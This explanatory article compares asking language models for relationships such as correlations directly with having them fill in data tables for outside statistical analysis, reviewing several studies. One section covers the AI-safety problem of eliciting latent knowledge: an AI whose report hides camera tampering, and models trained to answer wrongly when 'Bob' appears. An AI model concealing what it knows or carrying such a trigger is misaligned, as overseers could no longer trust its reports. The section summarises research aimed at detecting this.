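# Asking a language model for a relationship, or having it write out the data first

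## What is the difference between asking for a relationship and asking for the data behind it?

A relational question is about how variables go together across many cases, such as how strongly countries' birth rates go with their levels of democracy. A user can ask a language model for the relationship outright, and the model replies with a number, called a direct estimate. Or the user can ask for each country's birth rate and democracy score, one at a time, collect the replies in a table, and compute the relationship with ordinary statistical software. The table is called a simulated dataset because its values come from the model's memory or guesswork, and the computation is called an outside analysis because the model has no part in it. In some experiments, the relationship computed from the table was more accurate than the direct estimate.

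### What it means for a model to hold a fact

A language model takes in text and produces more text, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by having the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout an enormous body of human writing, and adjusting them to make the actual next token more likely. Nobody enters facts by hand, but predicting text about Kenya well requires information about Kenya. Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) point out in *Automated Social Science* that models trained on this simple objective develop a surprisingly sophisticated picture of the world, at least as people have written about it.

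A language model doesn't store a fact such as Kenya's birth rate in a single place in its weights, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's behaviour to define whether it holds a fact. The test takes a fact from a Wikipedia article and gives the model the text up to the point where the crucial name or date would appear. The model then either continues the text or answers a question about the missing item. If it gets the item right in more than half of its replies, the fact counts as encoded. To count as knowing the fact, the model must answer four differently worded questions without the article, two of them in reverse. For example, it may correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. A model can therefore encode a fact and still fail to recall it when asked.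 Of 2,150 such facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98%, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25–33%.

Kenya's birth rate appears in many documents, but the correlation between birth rate and a democracy index across a particular set of fifty countries in 2022 may appear in none. If so, the model has no sentence to recall and must either calculate the correlation or guess.

### Five countries, ten values

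A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. At 1 they fit a rising line exactly, at −1 they fit a falling line exactly, and at 0 they have no straight-line tendency. A regression coefficient measures how much one variable changes, in its own units, when another goes up by one. In an art auction that Manning and colleagues simulated, an extra dollar in a bidder's budget raised the final price by about 30 cents, so the regression coefficient was about 0.30.

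Suppose a model gives the ten values in the second and third columns below, each in answer to a separate question. The countries are invented. Each country is usually called an entity, and each value a cell.

| Country | Births per 1,000 people | Democracy score (0–10) | Births minus mean | Score minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arland | 10 | 8 | −10 | 2 | −20 |
| Belmark | 15 | 9 | −5 | 3 | −15 |
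| Corvia | 20 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Dunmar | 25 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Estova | 30 | 2 | 10 | −4 | −40 |

The mean birth rate is 20 and the mean score is 6. The last three columns hold each country's distance from those means and the product of the two distances. The products add up to −75. The squared distances add up to 250 for births (100 + 25 + 0 + 25 + 100) and to 30 for the scores (4 + 9 + 1 + 0 + 16). The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of 250 × 30:

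−75 ÷ √7,500 = −75 ÷ 86.6 ≈ −0.87

The regression coefficient of the score on the birth rate is −75 ÷ 250 = −0.3, so each additional birth per 1,000 people goes with a score 0.3 points lower. This coefficient is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the score's standard deviation to the birth rate's, here about 0.35.

Someone then asks the same model for the correlation directly, and it replies "−0.5". We would need the real values to know which figure is closer to the truth. The −0.87 is correct for the table, so if it is wrong about the five countries, the error is in the cells, which anyone can look up one at a time. The −0.5 can't be checked this way because the model gave no values behind it. But the table is only as reliable as its cell fidelity, the degree to which the simulated values match the real ones. If the model made up the ten values, the answer is worthless even though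 the arithmetic is correct.

Zabaleta and Lehman (2025), in *Simulating Tabular Datasets through LLMs to Rapidly Explore Hypotheses about Real-World Entities*, ran this comparison on animals and countries, using existing datasets that gave them real values to check against. In their basic procedure, they asked the model for one cell at a time. For countries, they requested its best guess at the value of one feature in 2022, in a fixed format, and told it to guess even if it did not know. They then ran standard regression software on the generated data. As a control, they also asked the model for the correlations directly, and its answers were less accurate. They interpret this to mean that the information was latent in the model, since it could produce the cells, and that it helped to go on "externalizing that information to run outside analysis upon it". Externalising here means having the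 model write out what it holds as data, so that something outside the model can compute on it.

### Three meanings of "simulation"

Zabaleta and Lehman call their method dataset simulation, but the word "simulation" can be confusing, because their model recalls or guesses facts about named entities. For example, a country's birth rate in 2022 has one correct value, which a reader can look up in a reference work.

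Manning and colleagues instead generate data by having separate copies of GPT-4 play people, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a mug. The buyer's budget changes from run to run. The copies exchange lines until the conversation ends, the system asks them whether they struck a deal, and a regression on the results estimates how much the budget affected whether they did. The copies produce these data by talking, so no reference work already contains the outcome.

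A third use of the word concerns repeated samples from a distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to output A or B, with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. It gave A all 200 times. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. Yet when asked once to describe the 70/30 distribution, it gave the right shares. That comparison is a little unfair, since the prompt had already stated the shares, but the same researchers ran a harder test on 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, without giving the model the shares. A single request for the whole distribution of answers came about twice as close to the real survey results as adding up the replies of 100 respondents played by the model, with distances of 0.22 and 0.46 on a scale from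 0 to 1.

In the survey test, the stated summary did better than the case-by-case route, the reverse of what happened with countries. Both results can be true because a model should give the same birth rate for Kenya every time, but giving the same answer every time ruins a sample that is meant to be random. Survey work of this kind has the model play a person, then treats the reply as one draw from all the answers such a person might give. When Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same simulated respondent 50 times, 57% of the pairings of respondent and question they tried produced the same answer every time.

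Results for one meaning therefore need not hold for the others. Zabaleta and Lehman make this distinction themselves. They began with simulated people, switched to facts about single entities, and left distributions of people to future work as a problem with its own difficulties.

### Four ways of answering

"Direct" is just as ambiguous. A model asked for the correlation in the five-country example can reply "−0.5" at once. It can also reason in writing first (called chain of thought), perhaps noting that poverty goes with both high birth rates and weak institutions, and then settle on a number. In that reasoning, it may also list the five countries with their ten values and calculate the correlation in text. Or it may put the ten values into a short program, run it, and report the result.

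A direct estimate here means only a reply that the model gives at once or after reasoning that lists no cases. A model that lists the cases has written out the data but still does the arithmetic itself. If the model runs code, ordinary software does the arithmetic, and the reply combines a simulated dataset with an outside analysis, even though the exchange looks like a plain question and answer.

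Studies do not draw this distinction consistently. Manning and colleagues use "direct elicitation" to mean a single prediction made at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always takes the most likely next token. Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, use a "direct" prompt that instructs the model to reason carefully about the physiology, draw on specific studies, and weigh conflicting evidence before writing a correlation on the last line. Zabaleta and Lehman print their requests for single cells but not their request for correlations, and they mention models that write code only as an idea for later work.

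The difference matters even for single facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that switching on a model's reasoning helped it answer simple factual questions correctly, even though these had no steps to work through. Some of the gain did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, Gemini 2.5 Flash still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% correct on one set of questions. Most of the gain, though, came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. When the model invented facts in its reasoning, a wrong final answer was more likely.

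A model with reasoning switched on probably won't always list the cases by itself when that would help. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a cue to the prompt raised recall by a little over one percentage point on two sets of trivia-style questions, so such models do not, by default, reason in the way that best retrieves their stored facts.

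Models in 2026 commonly use all four ways of answering. A 2024 finding that "direct" estimates are poor is therefore weak evidence about a current model that is allowed to run code. Anyone repeating the comparison has to record what the model did before it gave its estimate.

### Where "eliciting latent knowledge" comes from

Latent knowledge, here, is information a model holds that does not show in its answer to the question at hand. The phrase has an older, subtly different use in AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that runs the security system for a vault with a diamond in it. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted footage looks good. Some sequences look good only because they involve tampering with the camera. To predict the footage correctly,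 the AI must in some sense have registered the tampering, but the footage does not show it.

People can train the AI to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can only grade its answers in cases they understand. In training, the AI would earn the same grades for reporting what a human would conclude from the video as for reporting what it has worked out itself. The two answers would differ only in cases where the human would be fooled.

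The original worry is that a model may contain information that it does not output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) applied this to language models by training some to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The hidden states, which are the numbers inside a model while it processes a text, often still contained the right answer. A probe, a small statistical model trained to read these numbers, could usually recover it.

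Relational questions may pose a different obstacle. Christiano and colleagues ask that the question-answering model run in about the same time as the original model, which makes sense if the answer is already in the original and only needs reporting. But a model that contains fifty birth rates and fifty democracy scores may never have combined them. In that case it has no correlation to report, and even an honest answer would be a guess until something inside or outside the model calculates one.

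## How much better did simulated data do for animals and countries?

Zabaleta and Lehman wanted a way to try out hypotheses with little effort, such as whether horror writers had worse childhoods than other writers. Many biographies contain relevant evidence, but somebody would have to read them all and record details such as divorces. A language model has already been trained on much of this material, so they had one fill in the data table instead. They asked the model for the correlations directly only as a control experiment, which takes up two short paragraphs and one plot. Their remark about latent information is based on that experiment.

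### One request per cell

Asking for one cell at a time takes 550 requests to cover ten variables and a democracy score for fifty countries. Each request ends with a line such as "Country: Namibia, Population ages 45-49, male (% of male population):".

*Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) describes three ways to get a table from a model: asking for the whole table at once, one row at a time, or one cell at a time. Asking for one cell at a time takes the most requests, but it suits the comparison best because the model can't adjust one cell to fit another. A model that writes a whole row can adjust Namibia's democracy score to fit the birth rate it has already written. The table would then reflect how the model associates the two variables, and a regression would merely recover that association. Zabaleta and Lehman did try including the model's earlier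 values for a country when asking for the democracy score, and they tried adding sample values to the prompt, but no variation was consistently better.

They also built a longer version for an experimenter who has only a hypothesis. The model writes its own prompts, proposes variables that would test the hypothesis, and gives each one a description and a range of possible values. Another request puts these proposals into a fixed format, and the model then fills in the cells as before. In an optional last step called self-correction, the model looks at each value again, explains whether it seems accurate, and confirms or replaces it. Only their experiment on athletes used the longer version.

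### How accurate the cells were

The animals come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Zoo* (1990), a public table of 101 animals in seven classes, with 16 features such as hair, feathers, eggs and backbone. For each cell, Zabaleta and Lehman gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, only the names of the animal and the feature. The model filled in 92.3% of the 1,616 cells correctly and got about 124 wrong.

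The model could hardly have avoided some of those errors. One feature is named "catsize", with no hint of whether a gorilla counts. Two rows are named "frog", and a model given only the name can't tell them apart. Zabaleta and Lehman also describe all 16 features as binary, although the number of legs takes six different values.

However, giving the same answer for every animal would earn much of this score. Only the 20 birds have feathers, so always answering "no" would get 80% of that column right. Always answering "yes" for backbone would get 82%. The model clearly did better than that overall, but 92.3% is a smaller improvement over such guessing than it sounds. When asked for each animal's class, the model was right every time.

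Countries were harder than animals. Zabaleta and Lehman drew 50 countries at random from 155, and ten indicators from 120 that cover population, mortality and the quality of government. Many indicators are near copies, such as the population shares of men and of women aged 45–49. A few describe the data rather than the country, such as the number of sources behind a rating. The outcome was the Egalitarian Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines free elections and free expression with how equally people share rights, power and resources.

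For each indicator except the democracy index, they correlated the model's values with the real ones and averaged the correlations. They scored the democracy index by its average error. The last column below shows the simulation error gap, which measures how much a regression's error increases when it learns from simulated data instead of real data.

| Model and request | Average error in democracy index | Average correlation with real indicators | Simulation error gap |
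|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.189 | 0.644 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked in a full question | 0.119 | 0.738 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked with a bare label | 0.132 | 0.770 | 0.011 |
| GPT-4o-mini, completing a sentence in a report | 0.171 | 0.394 | 0.087 |
| GPT-4o-mini, completing a label in a report | 0.160 | 0.253 | 0.153 |

Not every measure improves as models get larger, although Zabaleta and Lehman write that they all do. The average error in the democracy index rose from 0.134 with the smaller Llama, an open model from Meta, to 0.189 with the larger one. The gap was the same for the larger Llama and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size, so only the comparison between the two Llama models tests the effect of size here.

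The wording of the request mattered as much as the choice of model. In the last two rows, the prompt told GPT-4o-mini that it was an expert historian and asked it to complete a document. The average correlation fell to 0.394 and 0.253, even though the model's weights, and whatever facts they hold, were the same. A low correlation in the table is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the facts.

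The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Zabaleta and Lehman adopted the bare label because it scored 0.770 against 0.738, but they report no repeated runs for countries. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which compares simulated and real survey answers in 30 countries, gives an idea of how much scores vary between runs. For a single survey question, the correlation between simulated and real country averages typically differed by 0.060 between two identical runs. An average over ten indicators should vary less than that, so the difference of 0.032 could be either real or chance.

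That work also compares the model's values with two baselines that need no language model, one predicted from a country's neighbours and the other from its income per person. The 2024 experiment has no such baseline. A model that had learned only which countries are rich could probably fill in plausible birth and mortality rates for most countries, so the experiment's average correlation of 0.738 doesn't show how many separate facts about countries the model has learned.

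The third experiment used 20 soccer players and 20 tennis players to test a hypothesis about the type of sport, the number of injuries lasting over two months, and the age of peak performance. With self-correction, the model's values correlated with the reference values at 0.625 for peak age and 0.581 for injuries, compared with 0.570 and 0.557 without it. Each correlation compares one variable only with its own reference values, so both variables could be roughly right and still have the wrong relationship to each other. The higher correlations therefore don't establish that the model captured the relationships in the hypothesis, though Zabaleta and Lehman take them as a sign that it did.

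The reference values for peak age are also shaky, because they came from Perplexity, an AI search tool. Zabaleta and Lehman justified this by checking the birthplaces of 20 lesser-known players in the Spanish league. Perplexity found all 20, while ChatGPT found only 10. But peak age is partly a matter of judgement, so it is harder to look up than a birthplace.

The birthplace check does show how quickly recall worsens for obscure entities. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) similarly found that models' estimates were more accurate for countries with higher incomes and more internet users. For Google's Gemini, the correlation between income per person and the size of the error was −0.52. A table of countries may therefore be accurate for Sweden and inaccurate for Eritrea, and a single average correlation would not show this difference.

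### The simulation error gap

People testing a hypothesis care more about what they can learn from the whole table than about single cells. Zabaleta and Lehman used the simulation error gap to measure this for simulated data. They train one regression on simulated data and another of the same kind on real data, then record each one's error in predicting real outcomes. The gap is the error of the regression trained on simulated data minus the error of the one trained on real data.

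For the animals, they used logistic regression, which predicts a category, to predict an animal's class from its features. They trained it on 70% of the animals and tested it on the rest. Trained on real data, it got 93.3% of the test animals right, and trained on simulated data it got 83.3%:

0.933 − 0.833 = 0.1

These percentages match 28 and 25 correct out of 30, a difference of three animals. If the two regressions differed only on those three, and each was equally likely to be right, the same one would be right on all three one time in four, so a gap of this size could easily be chance.

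When asked directly for each animal's class, the model was right every time, while the outside analysis was right 83% of the time. This doesn't count against the idea, because "What kind of animal is a newt?" is a question about one entity, not about how variables are related. Since the simulated classes had no errors, any real loss came from errors in the simulated features.

For countries, the regression predicted the democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. The gap was the difference between two median errors on about ten test countries, and with the best prompt it was 0.011. A gap this small could mean that the simulated data are nearly as good as the real data, or that the indicators predict democracy so badly that even real data don't help much. The printed results include only the gap, so readers can't tell which is true.

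For the athletes, self-correction reduced the gap from 1.791 to 1.325, but the error bars overlapped heavily. Zabaleta and Lehman suspect the second problem here, that sport and injuries may not explain peak age well even in real data, which would limit how much improving the cells could help.

The gap also measures prediction, not the accuracy of any particular relationship. When several indicators are nearly identical, regressions with very different coefficients can make almost the same predictions. A gap of 0.011 therefore isn't directly comparable to an error of 0.483 in a stated correlation.

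### How far off the direct estimates were

For the control with animals, the researchers asked the model for the correlation between each feature and each class. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables when yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The model's answers differed from the real values by 0.321 on average. For countries, they asked for the correlations between some of the indicators and the democracy index, and the answers were off by 0.483 on average.

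Whether 0.321 is bad depends on the size of the real correlations. Someone who answered "zero" every time would miss by exactly their average size, which Zabaleta and Lehman don't report. The class sizes in the animal table are enough to work it out for feathers, though, because every bird has them and no other animal does. The correlation between having feathers and being a bird is 1. For any other class with *n* members, it is

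−√(20/81 × *n*/(101 − *n*))

The first fraction is the number of animals with feathers divided by the number without, and the second is the number of animals in the class divided by the number outside it. For the 41 mammals, this gives −√(20/81 × 41/60) ≈ −0.41.

| Class | Animals | Real correlation with feathers | Same correlation with eight wrong cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 20 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
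| Mammals | 41 | −0.41 | −0.32 |
| Fish | 13 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Other invertebrates | 10 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Insects | 8 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| Reptiles | 5 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Amphibians | 4 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

The seven real correlations for feathers average 0.30, ignoring signs, so answering zero every time would give an average error of 0.30. The error would be 0.37 for milk, which distinguishes mammals, and 0.33 for backbones. These features follow the classes about as closely as a feature can. Others, such as whether an animal is a predator or domestic, vary within classes and must have weaker correlations. The average error from answering zero across all 16 features is therefore probably around 0.3 or lower, and GPT-4o-mini's direct estimates were probably no better than that.

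That is a surprisingly poor result for a model that could name the class of every animal. The model may have been unable to turn simple biology into a correlation, or the question, which is unpublished, may have been flawed. Zabaleta and Lehman don't say whether they listed the animals, explained the Matthews coefficient, or let the model reason before it answered.

One of these explanations, that the model didn't have the list of animals, could account for only a small part of the 0.321 error for feathers. The figure of −0.41 for mammals depends on this table containing 41 of them, so a model couldn't work it out without the list. But if it used the fact that only birds have feathers and treated all seven classes as equally large, it would give 1 for birds and −0.17 for each of the others, and would miss by only 0.06 on average.

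Zabaleta and Lehman also don't report how far the correlations in their simulated animal table were from the real ones. The last column above gives a rough idea. At the average error rate, about eight of the 101 cells in a column would be wrong. If the model left two birds without feathers and gave feathers to three mammals, a fish, an insect and one of the other invertebrates, the correlation with birds would drop from 1.00 to 0.77, and the seven correlations would be off by 0.07 on average.

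Real errors would not be spread so evenly across features. The model probably made almost none on feathers and many on "catsize". Still, the difference between 0.07 and 0.321 is large enough that the simulated table very likely did better for the animals, although nobody has published the figure.

For countries, the evidence is a plot of the real, simulated and directly stated correlations side by side. According to its caption, the direct estimates were consistently worse. Zabaleta and Lehman limit their conclusion about latent information to this experiment, but again they give no average error for the simulated table. They also don't give the average size of the real correlations. If it was below 0.483, guessing zero for every correlation would have been more accurate than the model's direct estimates here too.

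Here, too, the model may not have known which countries were in the sample, but that would make little difference. A correlation of 0.5 across all 155 countries would typically shift by about 0.07 in a random sample of 50.

### Was the comparison fair?

Zabaleta and Lehman tried four kinds of prompt for simulating the country data, and the average correlation ranged from 0.253 to 0.770 depending on the prompt. They report no such search for the direct question. If its wording matters half as much, a better prompt might have closed much of the gap between the two methods. They also don't name the model that gave the direct estimates for countries, although they used GPT-4o-mini in most of their other tests.

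A single direct answer is also noisy. When Kabus and colleagues asked a model for the same medical correlation 50 times, the answers typically had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.3. A correlation computed from 50 countries draws on 100 separate replies, so one stray value has a limited effect. A fairer test would ask the same direct question many times and average the answers. If the averaged estimates were still off by 0.4 or more, noise could not be the reason.

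The model may also have memorised the data. The animal table has been public since 1990, and Zabaleta and Lehman acknowledge that models have information about it. The World Bank publishes the country indicators. If these tables were in the model's training data, it could have reproduced the cells without much general knowledge of animals or countries.

Memorised cells are consistent with the idea that a model can hold facts without being able to state the relationship between them, since a memorised World Bank figure is still a fact the model holds. But they are a reason to doubt that the cells would be as good for a new topic that nobody has put in a table, which is what Zabaleta and Lehman want the method for. They tested this on athletes, and the correlations were around 0.6. That experiment had no direct estimates to compare.

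### Tests with newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the comparison, with these models or newer ones. Later researchers have tested each method separately, usually for other purposes.

Asking directly for the relationship looks better in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (Gong and Castro Fernandez, 2025). The researchers wanted to find surprising correlations automatically, so they needed to know what a well-informed reader would expect. They described pairs of variables and their context to GPT-4o, the larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, and asked for the correlation in each of 2,096 pairs, nearly all from public tables on the data-sharing site Kaggle. They then smoothed the probabilities the model gave to each possible number into a curve and took the peak, rather than simply accepting the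 number it wrote.

The peak had the right sign in 78.8% of cases and differed from the real correlation by 0.26 on average. An uninformed baseline was off by 0.51, because the researchers had selected the pairs so that strong correlations were as common as weak ones. GPT-4o's error was therefore about half the baseline's. The direct estimates for the animals were probably no better than uninformed guesses. The two results don't contradict each other, since the tables, the model and the prompt all differ, but 0.321 and 0.483 are poor guides to how well direct questions can work.

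Gong and Castro Fernandez also had the model state how uncertain it was. In 74% of cases it gave a standard deviation of 0.1, whatever the variables were. It seems to have assumed a sample of 100 and reported the random variation such a sample would have. So the 0.1 in a direct estimate of "−0.5, give or take 0.1" is not very reliable.

Researchers can also test direct statements against one another, without knowing the real effects. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, asked models how strongly one socioeconomic indicator affects another, then checked whether the answers for different pairs were compatible. In one example, each pair of three variables has a correlation of 0.5. Suppose someone claims that the first variable affects the second, and that both affect the third, with a total effect of 0.5 in each case. The second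 and third variables should then have a correlation of 0.625, because the claimed effect gives 0.5 and their shared dependence on the first adds 0.125. The actual correlation is 0.5, so the claims hold only if a hidden influence happens to cancel the extra 0.125, which is implausible.

The models' scores on this test varied widely and rose with their general ability. If stronger models give more coherent direct answers, part of the 2024 result may have been due to the models being weak. This is uncertain, because coherent answers can still be wrong and effects are not the same as correlations.

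Results for the table route mostly concern simulated people, who are harder to get right than recorded facts. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) gave GPT-4o a level of agreement with one statement, asked it to predict the level for another, and computed correlations from the replies. These correlations were in roughly the right order, even among statements with little similarity in meaning, where their ranking had a correlation of 0.724 with the human ranking. But GPT-4o reliably made the associations too strong. It had one answer in its prompt while it produced the other, so it could make the two consistent, which it can't do when each cell is requested separately.

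Settings can also change the size and direction of the computed relationship. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) simulated answers to two psychological scales, which measure belief in a just world and trust in gut feelings. The correlation among real people was 0.26, but the simulated data gave anything from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the model, the prompt and other settings. The closest result, 0.24, came from ChatGPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, which allows some randomness in the replies. Raising only the temperature, to 1.5, changed the correlation to −0.18.

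This problem persists in newer models. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), models simulated respondents in the 27 countries of the European Union. For Anthropic's Claude, the correlation between simulated and real country averages was between 0.63 and 0.70 on three outcomes. On one of those outcomes, the correlation was 0.65 for Claude, 0.185 for OpenAI's GPT and 0.193 for xAI's Grok. A relationship across countries computed from the GPT or Grok figures for that outcome would be based on averages that had little to do with the real ones.

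## Can a model predict the outcome of a simulation it could run?

A model can't recall the final price in an invented art auction the way it can recall a country's birth rate. Manning and colleagues held such auctions with copies of GPT-4 as the bidders, and also asked GPT-4 to predict the results without holding them. The predictions were poor, and they concluded that the model "knows more than it can (immediately) tell". They kept that conclusion in the version published at an economics and computing conference in 2026.

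### From one sentence to an experiment

The system needs only a short description of a scene, such as "two people bargaining over a mug". It then uses more than 50 prepared prompts to guide GPT-4 through designing an experiment. GPT-4 lists the people involved, an outcome to measure and some possible causes. For the mug, the outcome was whether the buyer and seller struck a deal, and the possible causes were the buyer's budget, the lowest price the seller would accept, and the seller's emotional attachment to the mug.

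The system then chose nine budgets and nine minimum prices, both from $3 to $25, and five levels of attachment. It ran one conversation for each of the 9 × 9 × 5 = 405 combinations. Each copy of GPT-4 that plays a person has a name, a role, a goal and its own private values. After each statement, another copy reads the transcript and decides whether the conversation should continue, up to 20 statements. The system writes its question about the outcome in advance, and here it records a deal as 1 and no deal as 0.

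For the mug, the regression gave this equation, apart from a constant:

chance of a deal = 0.037 × budget − 0.035 × minimum price − 0.025 × attachment

Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points, and each step up in attachment lowered it by 2.5 points.

### What makes the equation causal

An equation like this is a structural causal model if the variables on the right are meant as causes of the one on the left. Ordinary sentences are vaguer. "The buyer's budget and the seller's attachment affect whether they make a deal" could mean that each matters separately. It could also mean that a seller who notices a rich buyer becomes more attached to the mug, or that a buyer who notices the attachment raises her budget. Writing equations forces a choice between these readings, which determines what the system has to vary, measure and calculate.

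Birth rates and democracy scores may be correlated only because poverty affects both. In the mug experiment, the system sets the budgets itself and pairs each one with every minimum price and every level of attachment. If deals are more common at higher budgets, the budget must be the cause, unless the difference is due to chance.

A careless analysis can still lose this advantage. Manning and colleagues also found that the buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price both clearly affected how long the mug conversations lasted. When they added whether a deal took place to the equation as another cause, both effects shrank towards zero and were no longer statistically significant. The deal and the length of the conversation probably both result from the same bargaining, so holding the deal fixed hides much of the budget's effect on length.

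### The auction

In the auction, an auctioneer offers a piece of art to three bidders, starting at $50. Each bidder has one of seven budgets, from $50 to $350 in steps of $50, which makes 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 auctions. The bidders don't know each other's budgets.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes a rising-price auction as one in which the last remaining bidder wins at the price where the second-to-last bidder dropped out. With budgets of $100, $200 and $300, auction theory predicts that the bidding will stop at about $200. The price should be the same if the richest bidder has $350 instead.

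The simulated prices followed this rule closely. Most misses occurred because the auctioneer raised the price past the second-highest budget in the last round. In 80 of the 343 auctions, the bidders reached the 20-statement limit before finishing, and Manning and colleagues left these auctions out of the comparison with theory.

All three budgets are given at the start, so running the auction adds no facts. Having the bidders drop out one by one is a slow way to find the second-largest of three numbers. In the table of countries, by contrast, each request could bring out a fact that the model had stored.

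### Guessing the effects

The simulations for all four scenes took about five hours and cost over $1,000, so it would have been useful if GPT-4 could predict the results without running them. Manning and colleagues gave it a diagram of each causal model, the values of each cause and the number of simulations, and asked for the size of each effect. They told GPT-4 in the prompt that these were experiments run on GPT-4 itself. They also told it to consider the units and return only the numbers, so it could not write out any reasoning.

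The other two scenes were a bail hearing for tax fraud and an interview for a lawyer's job. In the table, effects on reaching a deal or getting the job are changes in probability, so 0.05 means five percentage points. The last column is the guess divided by the simulated effect, ignoring signs.

| Outcome | Cause | Effect in simulations | GPT-4's guess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal for the mug | Buyer's budget, per dollar | 0.037 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
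| Deal for the mug | Seller's minimum price, per dollar | −0.035 | −0.07 | 2.00 |
| Deal for the mug | Seller's attachment, per level | −0.025 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Auction price | Bidder 1's budget, per dollar | $0.35 | $0.50 | 1.43 |
| Auction price | Bidder 2's budget, per dollar | $0.29 | $0.50 | 1.72 |
| Auction price | Bidder 3's budget, per dollar | $0.31 | $0.50 | 1.61 |
| Bail | Each previous conviction | $522 | $5,000 | 9.59 |
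| Bail | Each case the judge has heard that day | −$75 | −$200 | 2.68 |
| Bail | Defendant's remorse, per level | −$1,153 | −$3,000 | 2.60 |
| Getting the job | Passing the bar exam | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Getting the job | Each friendly phrase from the interviewer | −0.002 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Getting the job | Applicant's height, per centimetre | 0.003 | 0.1 | 33.33 |

GPT-4 correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 10 of the 12 cases, and whether the effect would be statistically significant, also in 10. Its guesses about the size of the effects were much less accurate, averaging 13.2 times the simulated effects, or 5.3 times if the largest ratio is excluded.

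Both averages depend heavily on the job interview. Friendliness and height had no clear effect in the simulations, so their ratios are huge because they divide by a number close to zero. Without those two rows, the average is 2.5, and the median of all 12 ratios is 1.9. "About twice too large" therefore describes a typical guess better than "13 times too large".

The two guesses are still very bad, whatever one divides them by. The applicants' heights ranged from 160 to 195 centimetres, so a guess of 0.1 per centimetre implies that the tallest applicant's chance of getting the job was 350 percentage points higher than the shortest one's, which is impossible. The number of friendly phrases ranged from 2 to 22, so a guess of 0.2 per phrase implies a difference of 400 points. GPT-4 seems to have given numbers that sound like modest effects without working out what they mean in these units.

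Manning and colleagues also asked for each effect 100 times at temperature 1 and averaged the replies. They describe the results as similar, but the sign was now right in only 8 of 12 cases. Averaging didn't fix the direct estimates, so noise in a single reply can't be the only problem.

### A check on the auction effects

For the auction, theory also independently predicts the size of the effects. Manning and colleagues note that each bidder has a one-in-three chance of having the budget that sets the price, so an extra dollar in one bidder's budget should add about 33 cents to the price. A straight line fitted to all 343 theoretical prices is slightly steeper than that.

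Suppose one bidder's budget rises by $50. By the second-price rule, the price rises by $50 only if exactly one of the two rivals can match the new budget. For the six steps from $50 up to $350, the chances of this are 12/49, 20/49, 24/49, 24/49, 20/49 and 12/49. If we add these up, the average price at each of the seven budgets, in units of $50 above its starting point, is

0, 12/49, 32/49, 56/49, 80/49, 100/49, 112/49

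The best-fitting straight line through these seven points has a slope of 20/49, or about 0.41.

GPT-4 guessed a slope of 0.50 for each bidder, and the simulations gave 0.32 on average. Both are about 0.09 from the theoretical figure. The simulated slope was probably too low because of the unfinished auctions. The second-highest budget averages $200 across all 343 combinations, but $181 in the data behind the fitted equation. The missing auctions were therefore mostly expensive ones, which take longer, and leaving them out lowers the slope.

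In the only scene where theory supplies the relationship, one direct estimate was about as accurate as the simulation, but it wasn't reliable. The averages from the 100 replies at temperature 1 were between 1.26 and 1.28, which is too high, because one bidder's extra dollar can't raise the price by more than a dollar.

### Guessing the prices

GPT-4 did much worse at predicting the prices of individual auctions. When Manning and colleagues gave it the three budgets and asked for the final price, its predictions sometimes stayed the same or fell as the second-highest budget rose.

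They then repeated the task. For each auction, they fitted the causal model to all the other auctions and gave GPT-4 the resulting equation along with the budgets. They also had software apply the same equation.

Each method's score is its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predicted and simulated prices. The last column gives the square root of this error, which is in dollars. One row is a simple baseline that always answers $200, the middle of the range of budgets. Its error can be calculated from the published mean and variance of the prices.

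| Prediction | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Second-highest budget, as theory predicts | 128 | $11 |
| Fitted equation, applied by software | 725 | $27 |
| Fitted equation, given to GPT-4 | 1,505 | $39 |
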